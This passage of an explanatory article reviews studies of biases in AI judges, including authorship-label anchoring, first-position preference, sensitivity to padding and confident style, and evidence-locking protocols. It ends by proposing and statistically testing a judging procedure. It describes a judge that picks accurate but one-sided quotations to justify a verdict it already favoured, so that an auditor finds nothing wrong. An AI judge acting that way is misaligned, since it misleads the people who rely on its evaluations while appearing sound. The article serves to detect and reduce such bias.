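Ignoring the conviction isn't obviously correct either. The researchers didn't set a right answer in advance, and treated a lower average weight on the conviction as the improvement. A better test for an AI judge would be to plant a known error in one answer and see whether listing reasons on both sides helps the judge find it. The lists themselves would be weak evidence of deliberation, because the models that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested could write persuasive arguments for answers they had correctly rejected.

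### Hard cases

*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025) used four preregistered experiments to test whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a legal rule when the rule points to a result that seems unfair. The experiments also tested how a precedent from a hard case affects a later easy case, how a precedent from an easy case affects a later hard one, and whether having to give reasons changes either effect.

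People reasonably disagree about how much fairness should count against a clear rule, whereas nobody thinks the bribe in Liu's study should have affected the verdict on self-defence. If writing reasons makes a judge follow the rule more strictly, that may be an improvement, or the judge may be dropping a good consideration because it is hard to put into legal language.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions from the models, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models, though it did affect people. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by fairness.

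This could mean that the models fixed their verdicts before writing any reasons, or that the instructions left them nothing to weigh. If a model already follows the rule in nearly every run without giving reasons, asking for reasons can't make it much stricter. A better test would use cases that the model decides differently from one run to the next.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models, which can answer either directly or after a chain of thought, so the two methods can be compared cleanly within the same model. They used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, and showed the judge every pair in both orders. They also gave the non-reasoning judge a rubric, a written list of what to look for in each kind of task. The table shows how often the largest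 model, with 4 billion parameters, chose the better answer.

| Task | Verdict only (%) | Reasoning first (%) | Rubric, no reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

Reasoning helped most on the difficult comparisons. On hard chat, it corrected 22.5 percent of the verdicts and changed 4 percent from right to wrong. The rubric did better on safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge can't work out by thinking harder. A rubric doesn't help a model that is too weak to apply it. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 48 to 44 percent on safety when given one.

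Jayarao and colleagues then added cues to the prompt and counted how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict. When the prompt claimed that 90 percent of people preferred one answer, reasoning raised this rate from 86.6 to 91.8 percent. With labels such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", reasoning raised it only from 91.2 to 93.2 percent, and on hard chat lowered it from 85.7 to 83.7 percent. The paper's text describes a gain for every cue on hard chat, but its table shows this drop.

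Some of the overall gain is probably a reduction in noise. A judge that finds fewer comparisons close will change fewer verdicts by chance. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter, reasoning also raised consistency, from 89.2 to 93.8 percent. They didn't repeat identical prompts, so we can't subtract the noise.

The evidence from larger models is mixed too. In the legal cases that Liu tested in 2026, one cue affected ChatGPT 5 Thinking less than it affected the Instant version, but another affected it more.

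Developers also choose whether the score or the explanation comes first in the final output. Putting the explanation first makes it possible for the score to depend on it, but doesn't always help. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found better training results with the verdict first, and the diffusion model LLaDA lost accuracy when Devasier delayed its verdict. The order should also matter less for a model that writes a long chain of thought before both. A developer can decide which order to use for a particular judge by running both on pairs with known answers and moving the label in each.

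### Locking the evidence

A judge that reasons first can still change its account of the evidence as it approaches a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure meant to prevent this. For most of their experiments, a language model wrote two summaries of the same document that differed in wording but not in meaning. The researchers then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by a traditional program that extracts sentences. Two people checked the pairs of summaries for 100 documents. One called 94 of the pairs ties, and the other called 92 ties.

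There were five label conditions:

- **Blind:** the judge saw no labels.
- **True:** the first summary had the language-model label and the second had the traditional one.
- **Flipped:** the labels were the other way round.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carried credible badges with no useful information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decided with flipped labels, then saw the true ones and could revise its verdict.

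Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each judged summaries under three protocols. In the plain protocol, the judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In the criterion-guided protocol, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the locking protocol, which the researchers call Proof-Before-Preference, it first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations and no verdict. It then had to score the summaries from 0 to 5 using only those notes, and add up the scores.

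The clearest difference appeared when the judges learned the true labels after deciding.

| Judge | Plain: verdicts revised (%) | Criterion-guided: verdicts revised (%) | Locked evidence: verdicts revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr 7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and ran the judges at temperature zero without repeats. With 1,000 comparisons per judge, sampling error would move each of these figures by at most about 3 points, so chance in the selection of documents doesn't explain the gap. But the study doesn't show how much the results would change with other prompts or larger models.

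Locking the evidence also made verdicts less sensitive to a summary's style. Padding one summary with redundant text moved 4 to 11 percent of verdicts towards it under the plain protocol, 9 to 14 percent under the criterion-guided one, and at most 2 percent with locked evidence. More confident phrasing produced almost the same figures. The criteria therefore made the judges more vulnerable to style, even though one criterion was conciseness. The researchers suggest that the judges gave confident phrasing credit for fluency.

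The output format is another possible explanation. The criterion-guided prompt printed in the paper asks for the verdict first and then the explanation, with no scores for the individual criteria. If the judges followed it, they named the criteria but didn't have to work through them before deciding.

### A preference for the label or for first place

The paper's main measure of a label's influence is the share of all movement, compared with the blind condition, that goes towards the answer the label favours:

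$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{\text{movement to the favoured answer}}{\text{movement to the favoured answer} + \text{to the other answer} + \text{to a tie}}.$$

Under the plain protocol, all five judges score 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with flipped ones. A judge that favoured the language-model label should score close to 1.00 in both cases, because it would switch to the other summary when the labels were flipped. The number of times each judge chose the first summary, out of 1,000, suggests a different explanation.

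| Judge, plain protocol | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels of either kind made the judges choose the first summary more often. Swapping the labels produced a net shift of 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. Mistral and Zephyr didn't change any verdicts. So adding labels had a large effect, but their wording had little or none. The researchers write that they randomised the order of the summaries, which should have cancelled out a preference for first place. The paper doesn't explain why the counts still favoured the first summary.

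The counts also change how to interpret the revisions. With flipped labels, Mistral chose the first summary every time, although it was labeled as the traditional program's. The reveal then relabeled that summary as the language model's, and Mistral revised 76 percent of its verdicts, so it must have abandoned the first summary in those cases. Yet when it saw the same true labels from the start, it chose the first summary every time. The label's content can't easily explain both results. Mistral may have treated the correction as a sign that its verdict was wrong, as Wu's judges did when a user disagreed with them.

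The anchoring score is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how many verdicts moved. With locked evidence and true labels, Qwen scores 0.77 because 10 verdicts in 1,000 moved towards the favoured summary and 3 moved towards the other. Under the plain protocol, 290 verdicts moved, but the score is only slightly higher, at 1.00.

Locking looks better on a simpler measure, the share of pairs judged to be ties. Without labels, the criterion-guided judges called 71 to 84 percent of the pairs ties, somewhat fewer than the human checkers did. With any labels, this fell to between 7 and 24 percent. With locked evidence, it stayed between 82 and 94 percent whether or not labels were shown, so the labels had very little effect.

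But a judge that always answered "tie" would do even better on these tests, because it would never revise a verdict or follow a label. The judges almost always preferred language-model summaries to much worse ones from traditional programs, but the paper doesn't break those results down by protocol. We therefore don't know how often a judge with locked evidence recognises a clearly better answer.

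Some of the ties also changed when Gemma saw the true labels. In the 1,000 flipped-label comparisons with locked evidence, Gemma chose a winner in only 77 and called the rest ties. If the reveal test used the same pairs, Gemma's 22 percent revision rate means it changed 220 verdicts, so at least 143 of them had been ties.

### A procedure for an AI judge

The steps below combine these remedies. Nobody has tested the whole combination, so a developer should treat it as a proposal and measure each step's effect.

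1. Remove labels, names, dates and remarks about what the grades are for. A program should keep the record of who wrote which answer, and the judge should never see it. If authorship legitimately matters, as it might for an answer about chemistry that the judge can't check, apply it afterwards by a fixed rule. Telling the judge and inviting it to revise would repeat the reveal test.
2. Choose the criteria and their weights before looking at any answers. Define them narrowly enough to exclude style, for example by stating that length is not completeness.
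3. Collect notes on each answer in a separate conversation, with the same number of strengths and faults for each and a quotation for every note. Let the judge write "none found", because a correct explanation of the seasons may have no serious fault. A program can check that the quotations match the text word for word.
4. Score each criterion in a new conversation that contains only the notes on that criterion. An instruction to use only the notes doesn't stop a judge from using the original answers if they are still in the prompt. The cost is that the scorer can't notice anything the notes missed.
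5. Ask for the explanation before the score, unless a test on known answers shows that this makes the judge less accurate.
6. Let a program add up the scores, and allow ties.

For weights *w* that sum to 1 and scores *s* on each criterion *c*, the program calculates

$$D = \sum_c w_c\,(s_{B,c} - s_{A,c}).$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for clarity. Answer A scores 4, 4 and 3, and answer B scores 4, 3 and 5. Then *D* = 0 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 in favour of B. If *D* usually varies by up to 0.25 between repeated runs on the same pair, the result should count as a tie.

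The formula prevents the judge from changing the weights to suit a winner, but it doesn't correct biased scores. If the judge's preference for B adds 0.3 to B's score on every criterion, *D* rises by 0.3 whatever the weights are. Scoring each criterion in a separate conversation should help, because a high score for clarity then can't influence the score for correctness.

### Testing the judge again

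After changing the procedure, the developer should put the label back for a test and repeat the swap. Otherwise the test shows only that the judge doesn't respond to something it can't see. The test should also include cues that hiding can't remove, such as padding and confident phrasing, and at least one cue that the procedure's designers didn't have in mind.

Small samples can easily mislead here. In the 200-pair example, 44 verdicts followed the label and 12 went against it, for a net shift of 16 points. Suppose that under the new procedure 28 follow it and 12 go against it, so the shift has halved to 8 points. The standard error of a net shift is

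$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}},$$

which is 3.6 points before the change and 3.1 after it. Treating the two tests as independent, the improvement of 8 points has a standard error of about 4.7, so *z* is only 1.7. The developer would need about 550 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

Frequent ties can hide the label's effect. A judge that returns a tie on 180 of the 200 pairs can't have a net shift above 10 points, even if the label decides all the others. A procedure that reduces the label's effect by making the judge miss more errors isn't much of an improvement, so the developer should include pairs where one answer has a planted factual error and report how often the judge picks the sound answer, picks the faulty one or calls a tie.

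### Why locked notes can still serve an early verdict

Locking stops the judge from rewriting its evidence after it has named a winner, but the judge can still favour one side while choosing the evidence. The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print for the locking protocol puts the labels beside the summaries, so the judge can see them while it takes notes.

Suppose essays A and B are equally good, each with three strengths and three faults, and the judge may quote two passages from each. A judge that already leans towards B can quote two of B's strengths and two of A's faults. All four quotations are accurate and the scores follow from them, so B wins and an auditor who checks the notes finds nothing wrong. Requiring one strength and one fault from each essay makes this harder, but the judge can still quote B's best argument with a minor spelling mistake, and A's neatest phrase with its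 worst error.

To test whether the label influenced which evidence the judge selected, the investigator should delete the notes and have the judge collect them again, say 20 times with the label on essay B and 20 times with it on essay A. Editing the notes wouldn't reveal this influence, because the scorer would choose A if given notes that favour A, and the verdict would appear to depend on the evidence. A scorer that can't see the labels should choose a winner from each new set of notes. If B wins 18 times when it has the label and 7 times when A has it, the label influenced the selection. Making the judge give a verdict before it takes any notes would then show whether it already favoured the labelled essay or came to favour it while taking notes.

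When the judge writes its notes on essays A and B in separate conversations, it can't compare them, so it can't choose a fault in one to offset a fault in the other. It can still be more lenient with an essay that sounds confident. To check for that, the investigator can rewrite the essay in plainer language without changing its content, collect new notes, and see whether the judge lists different faults.
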